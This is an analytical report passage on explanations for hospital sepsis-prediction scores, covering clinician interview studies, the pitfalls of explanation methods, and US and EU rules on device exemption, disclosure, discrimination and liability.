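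### Duke's case for doing without reasons

Sendak and colleagues give several arguments for that decision. American regulations promote the same treatment for sepsis whatever its cause, so knowing why the model flagged a patient would not change her treatment. Sepsis also has no agreed definition, and researchers only partly understand how it develops. If experts reading the same chart disagree about whether a patient has sepsis, it is hard to define a correct explanation of the patient's score.

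They also compare the score to a laboratory test. Most physicians could not describe how an analyser measures lactate, but they know the test's sensitivity and specificity, and they rely on regulators to check that it works. The Duke team tried to earn similar reliance on Sepsis Watch by comparing the model with other ways of predicting sepsis in local patients, and by presenting its failures as well as its successes at staff meetings. Explanations would also require physicians to learn some statistics and spend time studying a model instead of a patient.

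The laboratory comparison is a good one, but physicians also know what can make a particular test misleading. A seizure can raise lactate, so a physician who has just seen one will discount a high result. Duke's physicians seem to have learned mainly from experience what causes false alarms in Sepsis Watch. One told Sandhu and colleagues that many of them came from conditions such as flare-ups of chronic lung disease. The team could have compiled a short list of such conditions by reading the charts of false alarms, without explaining any individual score.

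The argument that sepsis treatment is standard is weaker. Treatment is standard once a physician has decided that the patient has sepsis, but the nurse calls before that, when the physician may still be deciding whether the patient has sepsis or internal bleeding. An explanation of the model's output might help with that decision. Even patients who have sepsis can need different care, as Adam Hart's patient with kidney failure did.

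Relying on validation instead of reasons also requires somebody to validate the model. In the 2023 survey of American hospitals, about two in five hospitals with predictive models did not report testing them for accuracy on their own patients. Clinicians there may have neither reasons for a model's output nor local evidence of its accuracy.

Sendak and colleagues conclude that a clinical decision needs an explanation, though a model's output does not, and that turning an output into a decision takes a lot of work. At Duke, the nurses did much of this work by reading the chart before they phoned.

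### Clinicians who want to see the variables

Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues (2019), in *What Clinicians Want*, interviewed six intensive care and four emergency clinicians at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto. They asked the intensive care clinicians to imagine an alarm predicting an imminent cardiac arrest that they had not suspected. The emergency clinicians imagined a triage score that rated a healthy-looking patient as high-risk.

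All ten clinicians wanted to know which clinical features the model relied on, mainly so they could justify their decisions to colleagues and patients. A resident who wakes a consultant at night, for example, needs to give a reason beyond a high score. One junior clinician said that a bare number would carry less weight in a decision than one whose meaning was clear. The clinicians were also willing to accept inaccurate predictions if they could see the cause, such as the model having no access to part of the patient's history.

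The clinicians in Tonekaboni and colleagues' study thought examples of similar past patients were useless when they were in a hurry, though some were curious about what had happened to those patients. They were more interested in which changes in the patient's condition had led to the prediction. Tonekaboni and colleagues conclude that an explanation should help the clinician decide what to do next. Naming the patient's age as an important input, for instance, doesn't help if staff would do the same for a patient of any age.

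A reason can help a clinician justify a decision without being evidence that the decision is right. For example, a feature list with a fast pulse and a high white cell count would sound as convincing for a patient in pain after an operation as for one with sepsis. In the experiments on decision accuracy, feature lists did not protect clinicians from being misled by wrong advice.

The study also had only ten participants, most of whom already knew something about machine learning in medicine. They were describing what they would want from tools they had never used, so they had little reason to leave anything out.

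### How a list of reasons can mislead

Most explanations of complex models come from a second calculation, run after the model is trained. For example, *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* describes how TREWS, the Johns Hopkins sepsis system, replaced each of a patient's values with the population average and checked how much the predicted risk changed. It then starred the values that made the most difference.

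Suppose a patient has a predicted risk of 30%. If her high lactate were replaced with an average value, the risk would be 18%, so lactate accounts for 12 percentage points. With an average pulse, the risk would be 26%, so her pulse accounts for 4 points. Lactate gets the star because it changes the risk more. The ranking used only the size of the change, so a star could in principle also mark a value that had lowered the risk.

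The method can fail when two inputs carry the same information. For example, a model might give a risk of 10% if a physician has ordered neither blood cultures nor antibiotics, and 30% if the physician has ordered either or both. For a patient with both orders, removing either one alone leaves the risk at 30% because the other is still there. Each order therefore appears to contribute nothing, although together they account for the whole rise from 10% to 30%.

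A popular method called SHAP avoids this by adding the inputs in every possible sequence and averaging the results. Whichever order is added first contributes 20 points and the other contributes none, so each averages 10. This splits the credit fairly, but it is still a convention. A physician who read that antibiotics had contributed 10 points might reasonably but wrongly think that the score would have been 20% without them.

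Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argued in *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2021) that current methods of explaining a model's output cannot be relied on for decisions about individual patients. A heat map on a chest X-ray, for example, may highlight a corner of the lung without showing whether the model responded to a shadow there, the edge of a rib or the quality of the image. A physician will tend to assume it was whatever she would have noticed herself. Ghassemi and her colleagues would rather hospitals tested models rigorously, although they accept that explanations can help developers find faults in a model.

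Later work on imaging supports them. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (2026) lists several failings of after-the-fact explanations, including that they are unstable and do not always match the model's logic. *To explain or not to explain?* adds that clinicians may mistake an association for a cause. For example, a model might give a higher risk to patients on oxygen, but that does not mean the oxygen is harming them.

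In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), Cynthia Rudin argues against using black-box models for high-stakes decisions. She points out that an explanation that always agreed with the model would be the model itself, so any simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases. If an explanation matches the model 90% of the time, a clinician can't tell whether her patient is in the other 10%. Rudin recommends models that people can read directly, such as short rules or points tables, and argues that they are often about as accurate when the data are well organised.

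In a study of pneumonia by Rich Caruana and colleagues, a set of rules learned from hospital records gave patients with asthma a lower risk of dying. Their risk was lower only because hospitals had been sending them straight to intensive care, so a hospital that used the rule to send people home could have killed some of them. Anyone who read the rule could see that it was dangerous, but the same pattern might have gone unnoticed inside a neural network.

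Evidence from hospital models gives Rudin some support. Kaiser Permanente's model is a logistic regression, which is much easier to inspect than Duke's network, and Kaiser has better evidence that its patients benefited. But eCART, which uses hundreds of decision trees, ranked patients clearly better than the NEWS points table. This comparison doesn't quite test her claim, because experts wrote NEWS by hand. A readable model fitted to the same data as eCART might have come closer to its performance. Her advice has not been widely followed. *Research integrity and data ethics in AI-driven integrated healthcare* reports that after-the-fact explanation methods dominate clinical AI.

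An explanation can also describe the patient instead of the model, as the warning about heart valve disease did in the 2026 study by Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues. A physician can check such a warning in the chart, and its usefulness does not depend on how the model works.

### What users of live systems said

Researchers have interviewed clinicians about explanations at several hospitals that were already using a score, which avoids the problem of asking about imaginary tools.

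| System | People interviewed | What came with the score |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis Watch, Duke | 8 nurses, 7 physicians | No reasons |
| TREWS, a community hospital | 7 nurses, 13 physicians | The model's inputs, with stars beside the most important |
| CONCERN, two Mass General Brigham hospitals | 8 nurses, 8 physicians, 1 physician assistant | Five kinds of input, with the importance of each |
| Q-ADDS, two Brisbane hospitals | 8 nurses, 7 doctors | No separate reasons, but a simple points score |
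| Epic's sepsis model, Chicago | 5 nurses, 5 resident doctors | No clear reasons |

The TREWS clinicians come closest to supporting Duke's position. None fully understood the model, and some wrongly believed it only checked whether values had crossed fixed limits, but they used it anyway. They saw little value in the starred inputs, and did not think knowing the model's logic in a particular case would change their decisions. They wanted more general information. One emergency physician asked which patients the developers had used to build and test the model, and whether they resembled his own. Others relied on a colleague's recommendation, or on having watched the system with different kinds of patients.

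But these clinicians could examine the patient. Their hospital's version of TREWS also waited for a sign of organ dysfunction before it sent an alert, so there was usually something to find. A Duke nurse looking at a chart from another part of the hospital had no such check, and might have had more use for a list of inputs. (Suchi Saria, whose laboratory developed TREWS, was also one of the researchers, though they write that they had expected clinicians to care more about explanations.)

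*Factors Influencing Clinician Trust in Predictive Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Schwartz, George and colleagues, 2022) found that users of CONCERN, which predicts deterioration from nurses' charting, wanted more explanation, both global and local. One physician wanted to know how many notes the model looked back over. Many users wanted to know the single value that had changed a patient's score to yellow or red, but there often isn't one, because the model combines many inputs. The dashboard already displayed reasons for each score, but some clinicians understood the system poorly. The hospitals had introduced it during the pandemic, when there was little chance to train people in person.

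How much detail people wanted depended on how much they relied on the score. One physician was content with very little because he saw the score as only an extra piece of information that might make him look again. Nobody asked for a measure of the model's certainty, although the clinicians in Tonekaboni's study had wanted one. Schwartz and colleagues suggest that people using a real system judge its accuracy by whether it agrees with their own impression of the patient. But a clinician who trusts a score only when it agrees with her will get little from it when she is wrong.

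Explaining CONCERN also affected the data it uses. Some nurses, knowing that the model used their notes, worried that they were charting incorrectly, and some had changed or intended to change what they wrote so that the score would match their concern. If many did this, the model's input would differ from its training data. The designers had also meant it to work without extra charting.

A simple score does not guarantee that staff will understand it. Q-ADDS, the Queensland Adult Deterioration Detection System, awards points for abnormal vital signs, much as NEWS does. Blythe, Naicker and colleagues (2024) report in *Clinician perspectives and recommendations regarding design of clinical prediction models* that nurses trained in Q-ADDS still complained that nobody at the hospital seemed to understand how it produced its scores. Clinicians would therefore still need someone to teach them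 how Rudin's readable models work.

The Brisbane nurses and doctors also wanted different things. Doctors found the points arbitrary and would have preferred the probability of a particular event, such as respiratory failure. Nurses were more interested in what they should do at each score. One junior doctor wanted to change the limits for a reading that was not a concern in a particular patient and see the new score. This would let the doctor learn how the score works by using it.

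Several warned against naming a diagnosis too early. A nurse educator had seen colleagues fixate on sepsis when the cause was something else. Blythe and colleagues recommend that models not suggest diagnoses before someone has assessed the patient. By that standard, a call from a "Sepsis Watch nurse" has a drawback, because the physician hears "sepsis" before hearing anything about the patient.

The mismatch seen at Duke also appeared in Chicago. In *End user experience of a widely used artificial intelligence based sepsis system*, Owoyemi, Okpara and colleagues (2024) found that nurses had trouble discussing alerts with doctors because the alerts did not make clear what had triggered them. Staff also could not reopen an alert after closing it, so a nurse who went to find a doctor might no longer have the original screen to refer to. The hospital was using the first version of Epic's model,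 a regression, so the software could easily have listed the largest terms behind each alert, and letting staff reopen alerts would have been even easier.

These studies cover 77 clinicians, many of whom had volunteered. The studies recorded what clinicians said they wanted, but none measured whether explanations led to better decisions.

### One order for blood cultures

The Duke physician who was willing to bet that ordering blood cultures would bring a call an hour later thought that cultures weighed "very heavily in the algorithm". He took the call to mean that he had been thinking about infection but had not been worried enough to start the full sepsis bundle.

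Sandhu and colleagues do not confirm that the model used culture orders, so this was his inference. It is plausible, because the model did use other clinical actions and produced a new score every hour. But the score could instead have risen because of the fever and fast pulse that lead physicians to order cultures. Other blood tests sent at the same time might also have come back within the hour and raised it. Or the order might have affected the separate sepsis criteria, if Duke counted a culture order as a sign of suspected infection, as many research definitions do. He may also have remembered the calls better than the times nobody called.

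Suppose he was right, and consider a hypothetical 58-year-old man with a cough and a temperature of 38.3 °C. The physician suspects mild pneumonia and at two o'clock orders cultures but no antibiotics. At three the patient's card turns red, and the nurse phones.

The emergency physician can't tell from the call alone how much it should worry him. Suppose he has ordered cultures for 100 patients, 20 of whom will go on to meet the sepsis criteria. If the order by itself is enough to turn a card red, the model flags all 100. Its positive predictive value is 20%, as Duke reported, but the physician learns nothing, because he already knew that he had ordered the cultures. A model that also uses other evidence might flag only 40 of the 100, including 16 of the 20. An alert from that model would raise his estimate of a patient's risk from 20% to 40%, which is well worth a phone call.

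A feature list could help him tell them apart. If the culture order ranked far above everything else, he would see that the alert largely reflected his own suspicion and should not count as a second opinion. If the list showed a rising breathing rate he had not noticed, he would have a reason to go back to the bedside. The list would not show whether the patient was infected, and it might not show the cultures' real importance if they overlapped with another input, as in the antibiotics example.

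The list could also lead the physician to dismiss a useful call. Before Sepsis Watch, Duke's emergency staff often took cultures but didn't give antibiotics in time, so treatment might stall for a patient like this one. Even if the alert adds no information about the patient's risk, it may usefully remind the physician to finish deciding on treatment. A physician who knew that cultures led to calls might also put off ordering them when busy, much as CONCERN's nurses adjusted their notes, though nobody at Duke reported doing so.

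A team at Duke worked with clinicians to design the Model Facts sheet, a one-page summary of a sepsis model with headings borrowed from drug labels. The sheet states that the model estimates a patient's chance of meeting the sepsis criteria within four hours. Among other warnings, it states that the developers had not trained or tested the model on intensive care patients, and had trained it to find only the first episode of sepsis in a hospital stay. It also states that the model is not interpretable and gives no rationale for high scores.

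The sheet reports discrimination of 0.88 on older hospital records and 0.94 on emergency visits from 2018. A physician might conclude from those figures that the model ranks patients well, but to know how often a call is right, he needs the positive predictive value, which is 20%. He could also learn from the sheet that the call is a prompt to assess the patient, not a diagnosis, and that the model was meant for use with emergency patients. Even if the sheet listed culture orders among the inputs, he could not learn from it how much this patient's order had mattered.

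Of the three, Duke's physicians regularly heard only the nurse's summary of the chart. She might say that the man has a cough and a fever, that his lactate is not back yet and that nobody has ordered antibiotics. This summary is the most useful for treatment because it includes what has not been done yet. But it does not explain the score. She looked for signs of infection after seeing a red card, and the signs she found may have had little to do with the score.

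The physician could easily mistake the nurse's summary for the model's reasons, or count the same evidence twice. If the model already used the fever to calculate the score, hearing about it from the nurse is not further evidence of sepsis. The nurse can add information the model did not use, such as a note that the patient has become confused.

She could also tell him most of what he needs to learn from a feature list. If she had learned in training that the model responds to physicians' orders, she could check when the culture was ordered and tell him that the order came an hour before the card turned red and might be part of the reason. This would not work for every alert, since many inputs are less obvious than an order, but it would have answered this physician's complaint without changing the neural network.

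### Who needs to know what

The physician complained that an alert told him nothing new, so he needed to know where it came from. People in other roles make different decisions about the same model, and much of the argument about explanations comes from treating everyone as one audience. *A Proposed Participatory Framework for Explainable AI in mHealth* observes that methods such as SHAP were designed mainly for developers and data scientists, who could use them to find a rule like the one about asthma and change the model. A nurse on the phone with a patient can do much less with the same output.

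Patients have had the least attention, and all the interviews described above were with clinicians. *The IHI Rochester Report 2022 on Healthcare Informatics Research* argues that lay people may need simpler explanations that do not assume clinical knowledge, a sensible idea that it does not test. *Barriers to and Facilitators of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Health Care*, a review, cites one study in which patients were more confident when a clinician's interpretation came with the AI's output. For a patient with suspected sepsis, that probably means the physician tells her what he is worried about and what he found when he examined her. Whether the hospital must also tell her about the model is a legal question.

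In the table below, "evidence" means that people in the role, or those they work with, reported the need in a study. It does not mean that anyone has shown that meeting the need improves care.

| Role | Question to answer | Information that would answer it | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediary | Should I call about this patient, and what can I say if the physician asks why? | The main inputs and their times, common causes of false alarms, and the patient's chart | Evidence for the need, from Duke and Chicago; inference that this information would meet it |
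| Treating physician | Does this alert add anything to what I already know? | Changes since the last examination, which inputs came from the physician's own orders, how often alerts are right, and what treatment is missing | Evidence that many want reasons, though TREWS users thought they would not change decisions; inference for the details |
| Bedside nurse | What should I check or do now, and whom should I tell? | The abnormal values to recheck, the recommended response to this score, and how charting affects it | Evidence from Brisbane and from CONCERN's users; inference about rechecking values |
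| Technical team | Is the model using its inputs sensibly, and has anything changed? | The effect of each input across many patients, unexpected patterns, and accuracy over time | Mostly inference; the asthma rule is one example |
| Governance committee | Should we keep the model, change it or switch it off? | Local accuracy, missed cases, workload, patient outcomes and known limits | Inference from what committees at Duke and in Toronto reviewed |
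| Patient | Why are you testing or treating me, and who decided? | A clinician's plain account of the concern, the examination and the next step | Mostly inference; one study cited in a review |

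## What do laws and regulators require of explanations and human review?

No general US federal rule requires a hospital to explain an individual sepsis score to the people who act on it. The closest thing to one is the test for whether clinical software counts as a medical device. Developers can avoid device regulation if, among other conditions, a professional can check the basis of the software's recommendations.

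### Four conditions for avoiding device regulation

Congress created this exemption in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the agency's current guidance on how it reads the law. Decision-support software is not a device if it meets all four of these conditions:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory test equipment, or patterns or signals from sensors and similar systems.
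2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's test results or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables that professional to review the basis for the recommendations independently, so that she does not rely primarily on them when deciding about a patient.

A developer can still sell software that fails one of these conditions, but the software is then a device and normally needs clearance or approval from the FDA, which the Johns Hopkins sepsis system received in 2026. The fourth condition is therefore a requirement for the exemption, and a developer who goes through device review does not have to meet it.

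The FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth condition by identifying the intended users and patients, listing the inputs, and describing in plain language how they built and tested the algorithm. This information is a global explanation. The software should also show relevant information for each patient and flag missing or unexpected values, which provides part of a local explanation.

One of the FDA's examples is software that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. The FDA counts it as a device even though its purpose is clear and its users have plenty of time. One reason is that the professional cannot find out which key variables influenced the recommendation.

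The guidance binds neither the FDA nor developers, and a court could read the statute differently.

### What changed for urgent alerts and risk scores

In its previous guidance, from September 2022, the FDA interpreted the third condition strictly. Software that produced a risk score for a particular disease failed the condition and counted as a device, because the FDA treated the score as a specific diagnostic output. Software for time-critical decisions also failed it, so a typical sepsis model failed for both reasons.

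The FDA defended its approach when it denied a citizen petition in January 2025, then loosened parts of it a year later, as Health Law Advisor's *Stranger Things* points out. The revision, published on 6 January 2026 and reissued with a minor correction on 29 January, no longer mentions time pressure in its explanation of the third condition. Under a new policy of "enforcement discretion", the FDA also does not intend to enforce the device rules for software that gives a single recommendation, provided that only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

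The FDA would not enforce its device rules against some risk scores, such as software that predicts future cardiovascular events from a patient's weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. It would oversee the same software as a device if the software predicted an event in the next 24 hours. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) cautions that the FDA's guidance does not make risk scoring permissible in every case.

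JD Supra's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* concludes that the FDA has widened the ways professionals can use software without it counting as a device. That may be true for slower decisions, but for urgent ones the FDA still considers time pressure and the level of automation under the fourth condition. Its reasoning is that automation bias increases when people have no time to consider other information.

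A sepsis alert therefore still counts as a device, and the FDA includes one in its list of devices, along with software that analyses hourly pulse and oxygen readings from the record to warn of deterioration. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) says that software predicting time-critical events remains a focus of oversight, and Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) says the revision is not a fundamental shift toward deregulation.

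Neither of the FDA's two examples depends on the model being a black box. Read literally, the guidance would also cover a program that added up NEWS points from hourly readings and paged a nurse, even though anyone could check the sum.

### Would Duke's arrangement qualify?

Sendak and colleagues write that they worked with regulatory officials to ensure that Sepsis Watch "qualified as CDS" (clinical decision support) rather than as a diagnostic device. They argue that the model only prompted clinicians to evaluate a patient. Duke told clinicians to weigh its output with other information, and patients went on the Treatment list only after the attending physician had reviewed the case and agreed.

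Duke launched the system in 2018, when the FDA had published only a draft of its guidance. The comparison below uses the 2026 version, so it cannot show that Duke was wrong at the time.

| Condition | Sepsis Watch | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| No images, signals or patterns | Used nurse-verified values from the record, but processed them in sequence | Doubtful |
| Medical information | Diagnoses and single test results qualify; a pattern of vital signs would not | Depends on the first condition |
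| Recommendations to a professional | A registered nurse counts as a professional, but the card warned of one life-threatening condition | Fails |
| Basis open to independent review | Gave no reasons for the score, and the decision was urgent | Fails |

The first condition is doubtful because the FDA defines a pattern as multiple, sequential or repeated measurements. Routine vital signs from separate clinical encounters generally do not form a pattern, while hourly pulse and oxygen readings do. An emergency patient's vital signs could fall anywhere between these two cases, which the FDA acknowledges lie on a continuum.

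Duke's argument fits the part of the fourth condition about reliance better than the part about review. A physician who examines the patient and makes his own decision is not relying primarily on the score. But he has not reviewed the basis for the score, and the nurse on the phone could not tell him what it was. The FDA accepts other ways of meeting the condition, provided they allow that review.

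Adding reasons to the nurse's tablet would probably not have changed the result, because the FDA assumes that professionals are unlikely to have time to review the basis for an urgent recommendation. That assumption is debatable, since some of Duke's nurses had time to wait for more information before they called, but the FDA could hardly base a rule on how busy a particular nurse was.

The heart-failure list is a better candidate for enforcement discretion because the coordinator who reads it is not making an urgent decision. One example of enforcement discretion is software that sorts patients with chronic back pain into conservative care or referral to a surgeon, and referring a patient to a heart-failure specialist is similar. The developers would still have to give the coordinator enough information to review the model's suggestions.

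### What record-system developers must disclose, until 28 December 2026

The federal government also certifies electronic record systems, and hospitals need certified systems to take part in a Medicare program that affects their payments. HTI-1, a certification rule finalised in late 2023, required developers to disclose how their predictive tools work in general. *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) calls this the first federal transparency requirement for predictive AI in certified records.

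HTI-1 defined a predictive tool broadly, as technology that derives relationships from training data and produces a prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation or analysis. It did not require developers to include such tools in their systems, but those who did had to give users enough information to judge the tools, according to Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

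There were 31 items to disclose, called source attributes. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists several:

- the tool's output, intended use and uses outside its scope
- its developer, source of funding and revision dates
- descriptions of the training and test data
- whether it used particular demographic data or social determinants of health

Users had to be able to access a plain-language version from within the record system. The Model Facts sheet that Duke wrote for its own staff includes some of the same information. But a developer could comply with HTI-1 without explaining any individual score.

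According to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026), the disclosure duty applies to tools that developers supply as part of certified software. It would therefore cover a sepsis model that Epic supplies within its record system, but probably not Sepsis Watch, which Duke built as a separate app.

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), the federal office recently called ASTP, proposed in December 2025 to "fully remove" this duty, which it called the AI model card requirements. It adopted the proposal in its final rule, HTI-5, published on 28 October 2026. The National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* reports that the rule also ends developers' duty to manage the risks of their predictive tools. HTI-1's requirements stay in force until the changes take effect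 on 28 December 2026.

ONC had proposed removing 34 of 60 certification criteria but removed only 14. It still removed every source-attribute requirement, as proposed, according to The Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026).

ONC proposed ending the disclosures partly because developers had reported that most clinical users engaged little with them. That is a weak argument, because a physician with 15 patients was unlikely to open a list of 31 items. The disclosures are most useful to the committees that choose models and decide whether to keep them. TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* reports that the American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep the requirements.

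Hospitals and clinicians also objected that they would now have to vet AI tools themselves. The Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026) adds that ONC may return to AI oversight in its next rule, HTI-6, though nobody knows whether that would restore any disclosure requirements. Meanwhile, hospitals can ask for the same information in their vendor contracts, though large health systems can probably insist on it more easily than small hospitals.

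### Hospitals' duty to look for discrimination

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act forbids discrimination in health programs that receive federal money, which include nearly all hospitals. A 2024 rule, 45 CFR 92.210, applies this ban to the use of "patient care decision support tools". The term covers any tool that supports clinical decisions, automated or not, including paper scoring tables.

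Since 1 May 2025, the 2024 rule has required hospitals to make ongoing reasonable efforts to find tools whose inputs measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability. They must also make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from each tool they find. In October 2025, a federal court struck down parts of the rule that concerned gender identity, but the duty to examine these tools appears to remain in force.

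The Duke model used age, so a hospital running it today would have to include it in this search. Using age does not make the model unlawful, because older patients are often at higher risk. The hospital would have to consider whether using age led to worse care for some patients. Suppose the model caught 60% of sepsis cases in patients under 65 but only 45% in those over 80. The hospital could investigate the cause, lower the threshold for older patients or tell staff not to be reassured by a low score. The rule does not require a particular remedy or set an acceptable gap.

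The required search covers only tools that use one of these traits directly. A model that does not use race as an input could still perform worse for Black patients, for example because it relied on patients' past use of health care. The general ban on discrimination would still apply to that model, but the required search would not find it.

HTI-1 made the search easier by requiring developers to disclose whether their tools used certain demographic data. After 28 December, a hospital will still have the same duty under Section 1557, but no guarantee that its record-system vendor will provide that information.

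### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates human review more directly, but its main duties for clinical models do not apply yet. These duties cover "high-risk" systems, and a model can qualify as high-risk in two ways.

Most hospital models would qualify as high-risk under the EU AI Act because they are medical devices. AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if EU device law requires an outside body to assess it. That law generally puts software that informs diagnosis or treatment decisions in class IIa or higher, and devices in those classes need an outside assessment. A commercial sepsis or deterioration model would therefore almost certainly be high-risk.

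The other way is through the list of uses in the Act's Annex III, which includes systems for triaging patients in emergency healthcare. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a 2026 amending law, postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for medical devices.

The later date therefore applies to most ward models, and the earlier one to models used to decide which emergency patients staff should see first. Sepsis Watch would be a borderline case in Europe. The department's staff used it to look for one disease and did triage themselves, but it also ranked everyone in the department by risk, and its first list was called Triage.

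Some models may remain exempt for longer. EU device law does not require outside assessment of many devices that a hospital makes and uses itself, so a model built in-house might not be high-risk under the AI Act unless Annex III covers its use. The Act also generally does not apply to systems already in use before the relevant date unless their design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a separate change that would remove most of the Act's direct requirements for medical devices, but it does not appear to have become law.

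Four articles bear on explanations and review:

- **Article 13** requires the provider, usually the developer, to make a system transparent enough for the deployer, here the hospital, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover its purpose, accuracy and known limits. They must describe features that help explain the output "where applicable", so the article does not clearly require a reason for every score.
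- **Article 14** requires a design that people can effectively oversee. They must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or override it, and stop the system. They must also be helped to remain aware of automation bias.
- **Article 26** requires the hospital to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The hospital must also follow the instructions, monitor the system, and suspend it if it presents a serious risk.
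- **Article 86** gives people a right to an explanation of decisions that significantly affect them and that they believe have harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The hospital must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

Article 86 applies only to the uses in Annex III. A patient whom staff sent to the back of the queue because of an emergency triage model could ask for an explanation. A ward patient whose treatment followed a sepsis alert generally could not use this article, even though the alert came from a high-risk system. (Article 86 is in a different chapter from the postponed duties, so a lawyer might argue that it already applies. But it depends on the high-risk category, which has little practical effect until the later dates.)

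### When one person reads the score and another decides

The table gives the position of each rule in late 2026.

| Rule | Who must comply | Who gets the information | Reason for an individual score? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth condition of the US exemption | Developers who want the exemption | The professional using the software | Partly | In force; guidance revised January 2026 |
| HTI-1 disclosures | Developers of certified record systems | Users of those systems | No | End on 28 December 2026 |
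| Section 1557 rule | Hospitals receiving federal money | No one in particular | No | Duty to search since May 2025 |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Providers | Hospitals | Only where applicable | August 2028 for devices, December 2027 for emergency triage |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Providers | People overseeing the system | Help with interpretation | Same dates |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Hospitals | Staff assigned to oversight | No | Same dates |
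| AI Act, Article 86 | Hospitals | Affected patients | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Emergency triage only; December 2027 in practice |

The American exemption is worded as if the same person receives a recommendation and decides whether to act on it. The third condition covers recommendations to "a health care professional". Under the fourth, "such health care professional" must be able to review the basis for the recommendations and must not rely primarily on them for a diagnosis or treatment decision. At Duke, the recommendation went to the nurse, who could not diagnose or treat. The attending physician made the decision without ever seeing the app.

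If "such health care professional" means the nurse, a developer could give her a full explanation and the physician would still know only what she passed on. If it means the physician, the explanation has to reach him through a phone call that the developer does not control. The phrase is even harder to apply to Kaiser's arrangement, in which information from the alert passes through two nurses before reaching the physician. The FDA's examples describe software that informs a professional directly and do not address cases where one professional relays the output to another.

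A hospital could solve part of this by letting the physician open the same screen as the nurse, or by having the nurse read out the main inputs. Either step would bring the physician closer to the kind of review the law describes, although an urgent sepsis alert would still not be exempt under the FDA's current reading of the law.

The AI Act is more flexible because it refers to the people who oversee a system in the plural, so a hospital could divide the job. But at Duke, the training, authority and access to the output that oversight requires were split among different people. The nurse had the training and could see the output, but at launch she had no authority to disregard a red or black card. The physician could reject the suggestion of sepsis, but he had little training and could not see the score. The governance committee controlled changes to the system but met only monthly.

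To comply with Article 26, a European hospital with the same arrangement would probably have to train the nurse and the physician and state who could dismiss an alert. It would also need someone on duty with the power to stop the system. If Article 86 applied, a physician asked to explain a decision would need a record of what the nurse saw and what she told him.

### Who is liable when an alert goes nowhere?

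American courts have not settled who is liable for an ignored alert from a machine-learning model, and no federal statute assigns liability, so ordinary malpractice law applies. The patient generally has to prove that a clinician gave less than reasonably competent care and that this caused the injury. Hospitals are generally liable for the negligence of nurses they employ. A clinician cannot escape responsibility just by saying that the software recommended the treatment or failed to raise an alert.

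It is less clear when competent care requires a response to an alert. If four in five alerts are false, a physician who examines the patient, finds another cause and writes down the reasons should have a good defence. The defence would be weaker if the physician dismissed the alert without examining the patient. The physicians at Duke who worried about lawsuits were right that a call about an alert could become evidence, but it would not prove negligence by itself.

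If the nurse never relays the alert, the physician can't be blamed for ignoring it, though he may still be negligent if he missed signs of sepsis he should have noticed. A claim could also concern the nurse's chart review or the hospital's choice of threshold, staffing and rules. When Duke required a call for every red or black card, a nurse who didn't call would clearly have violated its protocol. After Duke let nurses skip some calls, a court would have had to decide whether the nurse had reasonably concluded that the physician had ruled out sepsis or started treatment. Courts often accept a hospital's protocol as evidence of proper care, but they don't usually treat it as conclusive.

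Even a clear mistake may not lead to compensation, because the patient has to prove that it caused the harm. Suppose 20 of every 100 similar patients die when treatment is late and 15 die when it is prompt. Prompt treatment would have saved 5 of the 20 who died, or one in four. Under the traditional rule, the family of a patient who died would lose, because it must show that prompt treatment would more likely than not have saved her. Some states allow a claim for the lost chance of survival, so whether a mistake leads to compensation can depend on the state.

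The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, so a patient injured by a defective model will be able to claim against its manufacturer without proving negligence. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. The directive leaves to national law the question of whether a nurse or physician was at fault for dismissing a correct alert. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability but withdrew it in 2025.

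In either place, much could depend on what the hospital recorded. At Duke, when a physician agreed that a patient needed treatment for sepsis, the nurse wrote a note in the patient's record. If the physician disagreed, the nurse moved the patient's card to the Screened list, which might not show what the nurse had said or why the physician had decided against treatment.
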